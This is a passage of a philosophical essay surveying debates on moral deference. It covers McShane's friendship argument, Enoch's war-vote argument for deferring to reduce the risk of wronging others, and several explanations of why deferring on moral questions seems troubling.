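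The argument also gives pessimists only limited support. If the doctor were wrong about a drug dose and the nurse gave way for the same reasons, her deference would support the same hierarchy, though the question would be medical. So her deference seems bad because it supports the hierarchy, not because the question is moral.

It would take Dular's point too far to dismiss what oppressed people say about morality on the grounds that oppression has damaged their judgment. In *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*, Dular and Ward object to philosophers who do this. People can absorb some of the attitudes that oppress them without becoming poor judges in general, and telling them that they are poor judges further undermines their trust in themselves. The nurse needs more confidence in her first reaction to the joke, and a colleague who warns her that women in her position have poor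 judgment is unlikely to give her that.

### Trusting a friend's moral word

Driver's deferrer and Peter both have a limitation. McShane (2018), in *The non-remedial value of dependence on moral testimony*, objects that optimists keep defending deference as a second-best option for people with defects. She argues that depending on a friend's moral testimony is valuable even when it doesn't remedy anything, because it belongs to the ideal of friendship.

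McShane starts from the fact that friends depend on each other for many important things. Depending on a friend makes you vulnerable to her, which expresses trust, and trust is central to friendship. Moral knowledge matters a great deal to how a person lives, so relying on a friend for it expresses especially deep trust. McShane concludes that ideal friends are disposed to depend on each other's word on moral questions.

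Covaci gives the example of a wife who tells her husband that an advertisement is sexist. He has seen it too and knows the same non-moral facts. In McShane's view, she is inviting him to believe her, not just giving him evidence to weigh. If he always declines such invitations and reaches his own verdict instead, something seems to be missing from the marriage, even if his verdicts are excellent.

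McShane defends a disposition, not a rule for every occasion, so the husband can disagree about this advertisement without failing his wife. For the same reason, she doesn't have to claim that people can believe things at will, or that they should believe a particular claim for the sake of a friendship. In her main argument, she assumes that the hearer is justified in thinking the friend reliable, so she isn't recommending loyalty over truth there. Later in the article, though, she argues that the norms of friendship can conflict with epistemic norms, the standards for forming beliefs well.

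Still, friends show trust in other ways, and many would rather persuade than be taken at their word. The wife might be touched if her husband said "I don't see it, but I trust you", but happier if he looked again and saw what she meant. He could also show trust by assuming she has a point and asking what it is. These responses seem compatible with an excellent marriage, so McShane needs to explain why an ideal marriage must include deference as well as respect and attention.

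A husband who believes his wife on a moral question only after he has seen the point for himself is ultimately relying on his own judgment, however warmly he listens. There is some value in sometimes accepting her judgment as enough. This makes it plausible that a willingness to defer is one good thing in a close relationship, but not that friendship is incomplete without it.

Covaci accepts that deferring to a friend can express trust and strengthen the relationship, but says it can also be bad in another respect. Ideals do conflict in this way. A woman who gives up a job abroad to look after her father may be an ideal daughter and still lose something by staying. But Covaci has shown only that deference could have a fault even if McShane is right, not that it does. She thinks existing pessimists have failed to identify a fault shared by every individual act of deference, and her own objection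 is to deferring repeatedly. That objection has little force against the husband who believes his wife about one advertisement, but it does apply to a settled habit of depending on her word on moral questions, which is exactly what McShane admires.

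## The argument from the risk of wrongdoing

A husband's mistake about an advertisement would matter little, but other moral mistakes do serious harm, often to people who had no part in the decision. Enoch (2014) argues in *A defense of moral deference* that when you risk wronging others in this way and know someone whose moral judgment is better than yours, you ought to defer to that person.

### The war vote

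Enoch, who is Israeli, uses himself as the example. As Knutzen retells it, whenever violence breaks out, Enoch is too easily swept along by the nationalistic mood, and weeks later he regrets his first reaction. His friend and colleague Alon is much better at staying sober and critical in the early days of a conflict, and quickly reaches the view that Enoch takes weeks to adopt. Suppose a new conflict has begun and Enoch has to vote on whether to fund the war. He feels like voting yes, but Alon tells him that this would be wrong. Enoch thinks he should vote the way Alon says.

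His argument has three premises.

1. Other things being equal, you ought to minimise the risk that you will wrong other people.
2. If you have to act, and someone else is more likely than you to be right about which act is wrong, you lower that risk by deferring.
3. Nothing you would gain by judging for yourself is valuable enough to outweigh the lower risk.

So in such a situation you ought to defer. The abstract *Moral Deference* adds that deferring can be admirable as well as obligatory.

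The "ought" here is relative to a person's evidence. Covaci points out that Enoch is asking what it is reasonable for him to do given his ignorance and uncertainty. A doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient with an undetectable allergy has done what she ought to in this sense, even though the patient falls ill. Likewise, if Enoch defers to Alon and Alon is mistaken about this war, Enoch has still voted as he should. If Enoch ignored Alon and happened to be right, he would still have acted as he ought not to, like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

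Enoch also has no safe choice. If the war is unjust, voting for it helps kill people who should have lived. If it is a justified defence, voting against it may abandon people who need protection. Staying at home doesn't obviously help, because that could also be wrong.

Since Enoch distrusts his own judgment because of bias, a pessimist who makes an exception for biased people can allow him to defer. But bias isn't part of the argument's premises, which apply equally to a calm, fair-minded voter who judges wars less well than a friend does.

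### What judging alone costs

Suppose Enoch has a 30% chance of casting a wrongful vote if he judges alone and a 10% chance if he votes as Alon advises. Over a hundred such votes, he could expect to cast twenty more wrongful ones by judging alone, and the people harmed would mostly be soldiers and civilians he had never met.

All of the added risk comes from votes on which the two men disagree. If their mistakes are independent, Enoch will be wrong and Alon right 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9), and the reverse will happen 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1), so they will disagree on 34% of votes. Once Enoch knows that Alon disagrees with him, his chance of voting wrongly if he sticks to his own view is 27 ÷ 34, or about 79%. His overall error rate of 30% understates this risk because it includes the votes on which they agree.

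Enoch doesn't have to be certain how reliable Alon is. Suppose he thinks Alon's error rate is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. The average is 25%, which is still lower than Enoch's own 30%.

Fritz finds the example convincing because Enoch has often disagreed with his colleague Alon about a military action at first and come to agree with him over time. This track record would be poor evidence if Enoch had agreed only because Alon kept pressing him, so Enoch should give most weight to the occasions when he changed his mind without Alon's help. The record also makes Enoch's case unusually easy, because he can expect to see for himself in a few weeks what Alon sees now. Peter, in Jones's housing cooperative, may never see what his housemates see. Few people have such good evidence about an adviser, and without it the second premise is harder to apply.

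Because Enoch is voting, the second premise faces another difficulty. Suppose a committee of eleven decides by majority, and each member independently has a 30% chance of being wrong. The majority will be wrong about 8% of the time, but if all eleven defer to Alon, the committee will be wrong 10% of the time. Deferring therefore makes a wrongful decision slightly more likely, even though it makes each member's vote less likely to be wrongful. Knutzen has a related concern, that mistakes can spread like a contagion through a population that defers too much. But the committee case doesn't help Enoch's critics much in his own example, because voters caught up in the same nationalistic mood don't make independent mistakes, so adding more of them does little to correct the error.

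### Taking risks with other people

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Enoch accepts that autonomy and moral understanding may be valuable for their own sake, but he denies that they can justify a greater risk of wronging someone. On his view, he could not justify himself to a family whose home the war has destroyed by saying that he had good reason to trust Alon's judgment over his own but wanted to work the question out for himself.

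According to Covaci, Enoch regards such a choice as self-defeating as well as wrong. Moral understanding is supposed to help us do right by other people, and someone who exposes strangers to an extra 20 points of risk to improve his understanding lacks much of it already. A similar reply works for autonomy, if autonomy is worth having because a person governs himself by reasons that include other people's interests.

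A pessimist could instead defend judging alone as practice. We let trainee doctors treat patients, despite some risk, because otherwise there would eventually be no experienced doctors. Enoch rejects this defence too, and a simple calculation supports his view. Suppose each vote Enoch decides alone lowers his error rate by one percentage point. He will need twenty votes to become as good as Alon, and in that time he can expect to cast about two more wrongful votes than if he had deferred. After that he is only Alon's equal, so he never makes up for the extra mistakes unless he becomes the better judge. The practice might still be worthwhile if Alon were about to move away.

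Enoch can also lower his risk of wrongdoing without giving up moral understanding. He can vote as Alon says and spend the following weeks working out why Alon was right, although the vote itself won't express any understanding of his own.

This argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that mature adults should never defer, all things considered. It is less of a problem for the mild view that Howell allows for, since the third premise leaves open whether Enoch loses something by deferring.

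### When people prefer authentic treatment

Skarsaune (2016), in *Moral Deference and Authentic Interaction*, agrees with Enoch that autonomy and understanding can't justify a greater risk of treating others wrongly, but he thinks the value of authentic interaction sometimes can. Interacting authentically, in his sense, means acting in a way that communicates your own judgment about what you should do. This matters because it lets other people get to know you and engage with you.

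Covaci retells Skarsaune's story of a city where everyone consults a highly reliable Google Morals before dealing with anyone else. Its citizens would treat you fairly and kindly, but you would never find out from their behaviour what any of them thought about how to treat you. Skarsaune expects most of us to feel that something was missing.

He then asks how we would want others to treat us. If we would want them to act authentically towards us, even at a greater risk of wronging us, we should do the same for them. Skarsaune thinks we want this when the relationship is close and the stakes are low or moderate, but that when the relationship is impersonal and the stakes are high, we prefer deference that makes the right action more likely.

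For example, suppose your brother has repeated something you told him in confidence, and he is wondering whether he owes you an apology. He has a 30% chance of getting this wrong on his own and a 10% chance with an app. You might still prefer him to decide for himself, because if he apologized on an app's instructions, you would learn little about whether he thinks he let you down. The added risk is the same 20 percentage points as in the war vote, but it falls on you, and you may be glad to accept it.

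This reply avoids the charge of self-defeat because your brother takes the risk partly for your sake, rather than gambling with your interests just to improve himself. The reply doesn't apply to the war vote, though, because the people threatened by the war have no interest in getting to know Enoch through his vote. Skarsaune also leaves mixed cases open, such as a high-stakes decision about a close friend, because people's intuitions about them differ. So he has found an exception to the third premise, but Enoch can accept it and still hold that people are sometimes obliged to defer.

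Even the exception may be smaller than it looks. Covaci argues that people can defer authentically, because asking for help can express a sincere wish to do right, and they can be open about having asked. Your brother might say, "I wasn't sure whether I'd wronged you, so I asked Mum, and she says I did." You would learn something true about him, though not his own judgment of what he did. Skarsaune can therefore say that part of the value is missing, but the loss seems modest.

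### Robert and his colleague

Covaci tests Skarsaune's view with a case of her own. She imagines a pleasant colleague, Robert, who she thinks might become a friend. She doesn't know that he grew up in a sexist family, is trying to change, and still has trouble recognising sexism. Over lunch she tells him that some people in her home country think women lose their right not to be harassed if they don't dress conservatively enough. She asks what he thinks, expecting him to find the idea absurd. Before he can answer, someone calls him back to his desk.

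Later that day Robert tells his friend Lisa about the conversation. Lisa says that of course it is wrong to harass women, however they dress. Robert can't see why, but he believes her, and at lunch the next day he tells his colleague that harassment is wrong however a woman dresses.

Covaci thinks the relationship is personal enough, and the stakes low enough, for Skarsaune's view to imply that Robert should have given his own opinion. That result seems wrong. By deferring, Robert at least learns the correct thing to believe, and people trying to get rid of sexist attitudes will probably have to rely on others for a while. He may not want to express his current beliefs, since he wants to stop having them.

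Skarsaune could reply that authenticity counts for something here but that other considerations outweigh it. Covaci finds even this strange. If Robert had given his honest first reaction, he might have ruined a possible friendship without helping either of them. She also considers a different Robert, who isn't trying to change and says the right thing only to keep out of trouble. She would object to his behaviour because he lied to her. He could have thought of the lie by himself, so her objection isn't to deference.

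The case is less decisive than Covaci suggests. Skarsaune's claim is about close relationships, and a colleague who might become a friend isn't close yet. Covaci also concedes that it could be good for the colleague to know what Robert is like before she befriends him, which is much the same good that Skarsaune has in mind. But Robert could have given his colleague that knowledge while still deferring to Lisa, by saying frankly that he grew up hearing the opposite, that a friend had told him it was wrong, and that he believed her but couldn't yet explain why. The main thing his colleague misses is an account of where his opinion came from.

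Enoch's argument does little to support Robert's deference either. Covaci says that finding out Robert's real opinion wouldn't have wronged her, so he hardly risked wronging her by answering for himself. His reason to believe Lisa has more to do with how he will treat women later.

### How much risk is too much?

Knutzen agrees that people ought to defer when refusing would be reckless. If you must decide whether to disconnect a patient in a coma from life support, and you have reason to think someone else is better placed to decide, you should defer. But he thinks most people rarely face such decisions, and Enoch's argument applies to far too many cases. If any risk of wrongdoing, however small, obliges you to defer, you must defer whenever you reasonably think someone else is more likely to be right. Knutzen says people only have to take reasonable measures against harming or wronging others,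 not live the morally safest life possible.

He compares this to being a parent. Somebody else could perhaps do a better job of raising your children, but that isn't a decisive reason to let them. You can aspire to be a good parent even though you will fall short and your children will suffer some of the consequences.

The comparison doesn't fit the war vote very well. Children usually lose a great deal if their parents hand them over to someone else, so they benefit from staying with their parents despite the risk, much as you benefit when your brother decides for himself whether to apologise. Strangers get no such benefit when Enoch decides for himself how to vote. A closer comparison would be a father who guesses what his daughter's rash is, instead of asking the paediatrician beside him, because he wants to be a more involved parent.

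Knutzen is more convincing about small risks. Enoch can say that such risks often don't justify the trouble of asking, but sometimes asking is no trouble. Suppose you are about to tip a waiter, and Alon, who is sitting next to you and is a better judge of such things, remarks that the tip is a little stingy. It would be harsh to say that you are morally obliged to take his word. Yet the small chance of being unfair to the waiter gives you some reason to listen. A threshold like Knutzen's can explain why you have no duty to defer about the tip, but not what would be wrong with deferring.

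Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, challenges the first premise more radically by denying that moral recklessness is wrong at all. In one of his examples, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener and not arsenic. In another, Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and is almost sure that eating a steak is permissible. Suppose both are right. Weatherson thinks that Carla still does something seriously wrong if she uses the bottle, because she endangers people, but that Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak. On his view, uncertainty about an act's physical consequences should affect what you do, but a mere probability that the act is immoral should not.

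Weatherson argues that someone who wanted to avoid moral recklessness would have an unattractive motive, which the philosopher Michael Smith calls "moral fetishism". Such a person cares about avoiding wrongdoing as such, instead of directly about whatever makes acts wrong. He admits that his view isn't particularly intuitive.

Weatherson's main target is the advice to play it safe, which Martha could follow by ordering tofu. Enoch's case has no such safe option, so his argument isn't an appeal to play it safe in that sense. But Weatherson also holds that what you should do depends on the moral truth, not on your evidence about it. On this view, if the war is just, that counts against any duty to vote as Alon says. Enoch therefore needs an "ought" that depends on moral as well as factual uncertainty.

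The charge of fetishism seems weaker against Enoch than against some other cautious people. A voter may ask Alon's opinion because he is concerned about the people the bombs will hit and wants to know whether anything could justify killing them. Most of us would also think the voter careless if he knew Alon's record and ignored it. Still, a reader who agrees with Weatherson about Martha has a reason to doubt the first premise.

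### Does the argument cover belief?

Covaci notes that Enoch is mainly concerned with acting on someone's word, and that his argument may not extend to moral beliefs. Enoch could vote as Alon advises and keep an open mind about the war. If he also came to believe that funding the war was wrong, nobody in the war zone would be safer. Enoch himself thinks there is something fishy about moral deference, which he explains by the emotions that moral judgments usually involve.

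The argument extends directly to belief only if a person can wrong others just by believing something, which philosophers dispute. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* describes the intuition that a belief can itself wrong someone, apart from any lack of evidence for it, but denies that this happens. If that is right, Enoch wrongs nobody by privately continuing to believe in the war, and the duty to minimise the risk of wronging people gives him no direct reason to change his mind. By contrast, Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, apply their duty to both belief and action, but they are writing about people who testify to their own marginalised experience.

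Lewis's pessimism covers only belief, so he can let Enoch vote as Alon advises without objection. Covaci's pessimism also covers action, so she has to say that even if Enoch ought to vote as Alon advises, something may still count against doing so.

In practice, it is hard to keep a belief from affecting what you do. If Enoch votes against the war but still believes in it, he may defend it at dinner, give money to a campaign for it, or encourage a nephew to enlist. Each of these could wrong someone, and Alon won't always be there to ask. So if Enoch takes his duty to reduce such risks seriously, he has an indirect reason to let Alon's opinion lower his confidence in the war, and perhaps to change his mind.

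## Explanations of the worry that do not blame deference

Many people who agree that Enoch should vote as Alon advises still think something is off when Eleanor takes her friend's word about eating meat. Innocent cases like Wedding don't remove that worry. Sliwa holds that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind, so she has to explain the worry without blaming deference.

Lewis calls this sort of account a debunking explanation. Pessimists treat our aversion to cases like Eleanor's as evidence that moral deference is wrong. But if we are really reacting to someone's trusting one side of a dispute, our aversion is evidence against doing that in any dispute, moral or not, and pessimists lose one of the main supports for their view.

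If some feature other than deference explains the worry, adding that feature to a case about ordinary facts should make deference look bad there, and removing it from a moral case should make deference look fine. Optimists have mostly tried adding the feature, by pairing each troubling moral case with a troubling non-moral one, while Lewis's best replies come from removing it from moral cases.

### Not seeing the obvious

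Sliwa herself gives the most alarming example. In Suit, a man called Sam is standing by a lake and sees a child start to drown. He thinks it would be good to save the child, but he would ruin his expensive new suit. He can't decide and nobody else is there, so he phones a friend he considers reliable. The friend tells him to save the child, and Sam believes him and does it. In a similar case, an extremist called Ron is angry with Tamara and wants to kill her. He isn't sure whether this is permissible, so he asks his rabbi, who says it isn't, and Ron believes him.

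Sliwa thinks the men's ignorance is what disturbs us. They want to do the right thing and have noticed that they are bad at working out what it is, so they aren't psychopaths. But a person has to be badly insensitive to moral reasons to need help with questions like these. Since Sam and Ron do need help, Sliwa says they should ask for it, because on their own they might make terrible mistakes. One might worry that such people would also choose bad advisers, but she compares them to someone with severe colour blindness, who can't rank his friends' eyesight but can safely ask almost anyone.

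A version of the case without the phone call supports her diagnosis. If Sam had weighed the child against the suit and worked out on his own that he should jump in, he would be just as disturbing.

Sliwa gives two non-moral parallels. Mark is a sexist who believes that women are less intelligent than men. Meeting many clever women at college, including the top student in his year, makes him less confident of this but doesn't change his mind. He then asks a male friend, who tells him that women are no less intelligent, and he believes it. Susan has begun to wonder whether sense perception is a reliable source of belief, and takes a friend's word that it is. Both cases are odd, yet nobody concludes that something is wrong with factual testimony. Mark is an awkward example because, although his question is about a fact, we fault him for his sexism, which is a moral failing. Susan's case avoids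 this problem, since her trouble, according to Sliwa, is too much sceptical philosophy.

Daniel Groll and Jason Decker took the idea further in a 2014 article. As Fileva reports, they think that a well-functioning person has a stock of "normal" knowledge, which includes the facts that burning cats for fun is wrong and that 2 + 2 = 4. On their view, something is the matter with anyone who believes either of these only because a friend said so. They hold that a well-functioning person can rely on testimony about both moral and non-moral questions outside normal knowledge.

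Lewis agrees that Sam is bizarre and that his ignorance may explain why. But he says pessimists never mention such cases, because their view covers only mature agents, who have basic moral sensitivity. Such cases do come up, however. Sliwa notes that a case like Ron's appears in Hills's 2009 article, and Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* uses Suit to illustrate the problem of moral testimony. Still, Lewis is right that Sam's case falls outside the pessimists' view, because Sam is hardly a mature moral agent. His case can therefore neither support nor refute the No Testimony principle.

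Eleanor's case is different, because a sensible adult can be unsure about eating meat. Fileva objects to Groll and Decker on this ground, pointing out that people are also uneasy about deference on complex and fraught moral questions. Nobody minds if you accept a friend's figure for a restaurant tip, even if you could have worked it out yourself and just didn't feel like it. Fileva thinks we would mind if you deferred on a moral question for convenience.

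Suppose that in the same restaurant one person at the table had only soup, and somebody has to decide whether it would be fair to split the bill equally. You let the friend with the pen decide, and you accept her view that he should pay less. You have deferred on a question of fairness because it was easier, and few people would object. Perhaps too little is at stake for anyone to care, but little is at stake in the tip either. When the stakes are higher, factual deference can look bad too, as when a father lets a friend calculate the dose of his daughter's medicine because he can't be bothered to do it himself.

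### Disputed questions

Sliwa explains Eleanor's case differently from Sam's. Whether it is wrong to eat meat is a hard question that involves the moral status of animals, farming practices and environmental effects, and intelligent people who have thought about it carefully disagree. This excuses Eleanor for not knowing the answer, but according to Sliwa it also prevents her from learning it by asking a friend. If she had happened to ask one of the equally sensible people who think eating meat is fine, she would now believe that instead.

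A friend who is reliable about moral questions overall can be unreliable about the ones that divide people. Suppose that Eleanor's friends each answer about 90% of moral questions correctly, and that one question in ten splits them evenly between yes and no. Half of them are right on those questions, so a friend picked at random has a 50% chance of being right. To be right 90% of the time overall, they must be right about 94% of the time on the other questions. If whether it is wrong to eat meat is one of the divisive questions, Eleanor can know that her friend is 90% reliable overall and still learn nothing about it from her answer.

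If Sliwa is right, pessimists have chosen a poor example. The No Testimony principle applies to people who know that their source is reliable, but Hills says only that Eleanor's friend is normally reliable. If this doesn't make the friend reliable about meat, the principle doesn't apply to the best-known case used to support it.

Sliwa draws a parallel with a painting. You have bought what you took to be a real Monet at a very good price, and you start to doubt that it is genuine. You then learn that distinguished experts have disagreed about the picture for some time and that both sides have evidence. You can't just pick one expert and believe her, however much you want to stop worrying. This doesn't mean there are no art experts, or that you should never trust one.

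Davia and Palmira find some merit in this explanation. They too find it suspicious when someone defers about whether capital punishment deters crime or whether God exists. But they deny that controversy always explains the suspicion, because they also find it suspicious when a man called Dave takes someone's word that torturing babies is wrong, which nobody disputes. Sliwa can answer that Dave's case belongs with Sam's. She offers several explanations, and each has to cover only some of the bad cases.

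Lewis's reply is harder to answer. He points out that a question is controversial only relative to some group. Evangelical Christians disagree about whether evolution happened, but biologists agree that it did, and nobody is troubled when someone takes a biologist's word for it. So he looks for moral claims that well-informed people agree on but that aren't obvious, like De Morgan's law in logic that "not A and not B" is equivalent to "not (A or B)", which many people need a moment to see but nobody disputes. As moral examples, he suggests the claims that you generally ought to keep your promises and show gratitude to people who have helped you. He also strongly suspects that the vast majority of moral philosophers would consider gambling, divorce because one has fallen out of love, research on human embryonic stem cells, and assisted suicide for a terminally ill patient in constant suffering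 permissible under normal circumstances. He says it would still be troubling to defer fully to philosophers about any of these.

Lewis's examples are weaker than the idea behind them. Lewis sees nothing bizarre in asking a trusted adviser whether people generally ought to keep their promises, but an adult who had to ask this would worry most of us nearly as much as Sam does. Embryo research and assisted suicide have the opposite problem, because Lewis has no survey to show that philosophers agree about them, and a reader who thinks they are disputed will react accordingly.

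A better test is the case of a man who grew up in a strict religious community that taught him divorce is always wrong. He discovers that nearly all moral philosophers think otherwise, and he changes his mind because of that. This doesn't seem especially off-putting. If anything is worrying, it is that he had to choose between trusting the philosophers and trusting his priests, who disagree with them. There is plenty of independent evidence that biologists know more about evolution than preachers do, but nothing comparable settles who knows more about divorce. So a question on which one group agrees can become controversial again when somebody has to choose which group to trust.

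Lewis also imagines someone who reads a philosophy book, follows a sound argument that eating meat is wrong, and becomes convinced. The question is just as controversial as before, but this reader's belief isn't troubling, so Lewis infers that Eleanor's deference must be what bothers us. However, the same contrast appears in the Monet case. You could reasonably form your own opinion by studying the brushwork and the sales records, though you would be foolish to pick an expert at random and believe her. In both cases, it looks bad to defer on a question when the people best placed to know disagree about it.

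Lewis makes a more damaging point in a footnote. He finds it odd to take a physicist's word that string theory is true, but not troubling in the way that moral deference is. Someone who believes the first art expert he meets looks gullible, but Eleanor's critics usually complain that she should have thought about it, not that she was gullible. Controversy explains why she shouldn't trust her friend, but not why she should make up her own mind. As Hills observes, worries about disagreement and reliability apply equally to one's own judgment. If thoughtful people split evenly over eating meat, Eleanor has no special reason to expect her own conclusion to be right.

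### Asking for the wrong reasons

Some people who appear to ask for advice want something else. Sliwa describes a daughter who always consults her mother about hard moral decisions and, when they turn out badly, blames her mother and says she only did what she was told. She isn't trying to find out what is right. John, who works in a laboratory, treats his lab partner the same way. He has a big ego and is very worried about displeasing his supervisor, so he relies completely on his partner to interpret the data and blames him for any mistake. John defers on a scientific question, but his deference is just as unattractive as the daughter's.

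Sliwa suggests that Eleanor might be similar if she is a self-conscious teenager desperate to fit in. Perhaps she wants to know whether her friends think eating meat is wrong, and doesn't much care whether it is. Sliwa's last example is Maria, who has so little confidence that she lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Maria seems to have given up running her own life, though she isn't dodging blame. Sliwa thinks it would be equally bad if she let him decide how she dressed and what she ate.

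The daughter and John make a convincing pair. The teenage Eleanor is less help, because nothing in Hills's story suggests that she is trying to fit in. It suggests laziness instead, since she asks her friend "rather than thinking further". Laziness isn't on Sliwa's list, but it would serve her purpose, as the father with the medicine shows. Lewis doesn't discuss motives among the explanations he rejects, so he has no answer to a reader who dislikes what Eleanor does only because she was too lazy to think.

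### Deferring to an equal

Davia and Palmira blame the choice of adviser. McGrath's strict definition of pure deference is close to a standard definition of epistemic peers, which Davia and Palmira take from Thomas Kelly. Kelly counts two people as peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. So in a pure case someone defers completely to an equal, which is a mistake on any subject.

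Philosophers disagree about whether you should keep your view, lose confidence in it or suspend judgment when a peer disagrees with you. None of these responses involves simply adopting her view, because she is no better placed to judge than you are. In one of Davia and Palmira's examples, John slaps a man who has interpreted his question uncharitably at a colloquium, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him it was permissible. If Stephanie is John's peer, he had no good reason to replace his own judgment with hers. If he had never considered the question and had no evidence about it, then Stephanie, as his peer, had none either, and believing her would be foolish whatever the subject.

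An obvious objection is that Stephanie may know more about morality than John does, even if they share all the non-moral facts. Davia and Palmira reply that a critic who uses the oddity of moral deference to argue against realism can't say this. If the critic says that there are further moral facts for Stephanie to know, the critic concedes realism. If the critic says instead that the answer depends on Stephanie's attitudes or culture, the critic assumes from the start that morality isn't objective. This reply works against critics of realism but does little against a pessimist like Hills, who accepts that some people have better moral judgment than others. Davia and Palmira themselves allow that there may be moral experts to whom we can defer without suspicion.

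Lewis makes a similar point about McGrath's definition. McGrath's conditions rule out a deferrer who is impaired, but an unimpaired person can still be a worse judge than a trained philosopher or a more experienced friend. Lewis also gives a case in which deferring makes sense even among equally good judges. One of ten peers believes a moral claim, and the other nine jointly tell her that it is false. If all ten formed their views independently and each is right 60% of the time, the probability that the nine are right is about 96%. On most subjects she should defer to them, but Lewis finds it off-putting if she does so on a moral question.

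Readers who share his reaction may not really accept that the ten are independent. People who agree about a moral question have often grown up in the same place or persuaded one another, and large majorities have been wrong before. If the nine had all copied one person, they would count as one opinion, and the probability would fall to 50%.

The peer explanation has the merit of distinguishing Eleanor's case from Tom and Sara's. Hills doesn't say that Eleanor's friend is a better judge than Eleanor, whereas Tom and Sara have a reason to trust their friend over themselves, because she doesn't have to pay for the wedding. But the peer explanation can't explain the reaction to Google Morals, because an app that reliably gave the right answers would be a far better judge than the people using it.

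### How to check a moral adviser

It is hard to tell whether the app is reliable. You can check a tailor's claim that a suit will fit by trying the suit on, but you can't check a verdict about abortion in any similar way. McGrath argued in 2009 that to find out how often someone answers controversial moral questions correctly, you would have to answer them yourself, using the same judgment you hoped that person could improve on. She proposed that moral deference strikes us as odd because we realise, perhaps only implicitly, how hard it is to tell who deserves it.

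Sliwa replies that nobody identifies experts in any field by quizzing them on controversial questions. You wouldn't test your doctor by asking her for the cure for cancer, and if there were a simple way to check the answer to a controversial question, the question wouldn't be controversial. She adds that we trust people in other areas where we have no independent access to the facts. You can't assess a witness's eyesight without relying on your own senses, or a mathematician's reasoning without doing some mathematics or trusting someone else who does. Her best point is that the lack of an independent check on your friend's judgment gives you no reason to prefer your own opinion, since you can't check your own judgment independently either.

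Although Lewis is a pessimist, he also rejects the explanation that moral experts are hard to identify. He notes that ordinary people take the word of leading mathematicians without being able to check it. He says that moral philosophers, like physicists, have doctorates, publish in peer-reviewed journals and win grants. People also rely on film critics, pay for etiquette classes and write to advice columnists. If moral advisers were so hard to identify, the widespread practice of consulting friends, clergy and columnists would be largely irresponsible, which he finds unlikely. Denying that there are moral experts does not help either, because a deferrer needs only someone better placed than she is.

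The comparison with physicists overstates how well credentials identify moral experts. A physics degree is good evidence of expertise partly because physics has produced accurate predictions and working lasers. A doctorate in moral philosophy shows that someone can construct and criticise arguments about morality, but two people with equally good doctorates may disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. Fileva denies that there are any academic degrees in moral expertise.

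A friend's record may be better evidence, but it has a flaw that Sliwa's replies don't remove. If you mark your friends' answers against your own opinions, the ones who share your mistakes will do best. Suppose you are right 60% of the time. A friend who always agrees with you scores 100%, while one who is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of yours, scores only 58%. This is a good reason to follow Sreenivasan's recommendation to test people on easy cases, where your own answers are unlikely to be wrong.

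McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, defends a more general claim. Her No Difference Thesis is that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they transmit epistemic warrant, which is roughly the support a belief needs to count as knowledge. Reductionists about testimony think you need independent grounds for trusting a speaker, such as her track record. Non-reductionists think you may believe her unless you have a reason not to. McShane argues that all the major views on both sides support her thesis. This is plausible, since neither requirement refers to the subject of the testimony.

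The thesis is compatible with McGrath's explanation, because McGrath also thinks the difficulty is practical, not one of principle. But if both are right, finding a good adviser and having good evidence that she is one should remove the problem.

### Track Record

Lewis describes a case in which somebody does find such an adviser. He offers it partly in response to a suggestion he credits to Mark van Roojen, that people like Eleanor are simply lucky. Epistemologists discuss a driver in a county full of fake barns who happens to look at the only real one. His belief that it is a barn is true, but many of them deny that he knows it, because any of the fakes would have fooled him. Eleanor has many sensible acquaintances who disagree about meat, so if her friend is right, her belief may be true by the same kind of accident.

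In Track Record, Andy wants to know whether euthanasia is permissible, and he is aware that equally well-qualified people disagree. Susan, a moral philosopher he knows, has often told him that some action was permissible or impermissible, and each time he investigated for himself and eventually came to agree with her. This time he believes that euthanasia is generally permissible solely because she says so. Lewis thinks that Andy gains knowledge, since he didn't choose Susan at random, but that his deference is still troubling.

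Andy's evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose Susan has given him twenty verdicts, and most thoughtful people would agree with eighteen of them. Only the other two are evidence of how well she judges when thoughtful people disagree. And a philosopher who thinks euthanasia is wrong might have agreed with Andy just as often. If so, Andy is like the person with the Monet, and controversy explains what is wrong.

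Lewis could repair the case by making all twenty questions hard and having Andy test several other philosophers, none of whom does nearly as well as Susan. Similarly, if later laboratory tests had always confirmed an adviser's opinions about disputed Monets, the buyer could believe her without worrying. But the cases still differ, because Andy's investigations depend on his moral outlook, while the laboratory tests don't depend on the buyer's taste. Susan's record may therefore show only that she and Andy think alike.

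Enoch's evidence about Alon has the same weakness, and yet Enoch's deference seems sensible. Lewis would say that this is because Enoch has to vote and Andy has nothing to decide. But Andy has also investigated every earlier question for himself, and nothing prevents him from investigating this one. A reader who dislikes how easily Andy gives up might feel differently about a man who had thought about euthanasia for months, was still undecided, and then believed Susan. Lewis doesn't consider that version. Andow (2020), in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, confirmed in a survey that people think differently about moral and descriptive testimony, but this general difference doesn't show what they would think of Andy.

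### Fileva's dilemma

Fileva suggests that Sliwa's explanations would make too much reliance on moral testimony objectionable. If a question is utterly uncontroversial, something is wrong with the moral reasoning of anyone who needs testimony about it. If the question is controversial, testimony about it is unreliable. So it isn't clear when Sliwa's view allows people to rely on moral testimony.

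Wedding is a fair test, because Sliwa offers it as a case of innocent deference. It isn't obvious whether Tom and Sara may ask Tom's parents for more, and nothing is wrong with them for being unsure. But the question may well be controversial. If they asked ten friends, perhaps six would call the request fair and four unfair. Sliwa objects that another friend would have told Eleanor the opposite, but the same could be true of Tom and Sara.

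Sliwa could answer that only disagreement among good judges matters. Some of the ten friends may be careless or hoping for money from their own in-laws. If the people who are good at judging fairness within families mostly agree, Tom and Sara can safely believe one of them. Similarly, in Rude, Anna can't tell whether her email is polite, but it may be obvious to anyone who is better at judging politeness.

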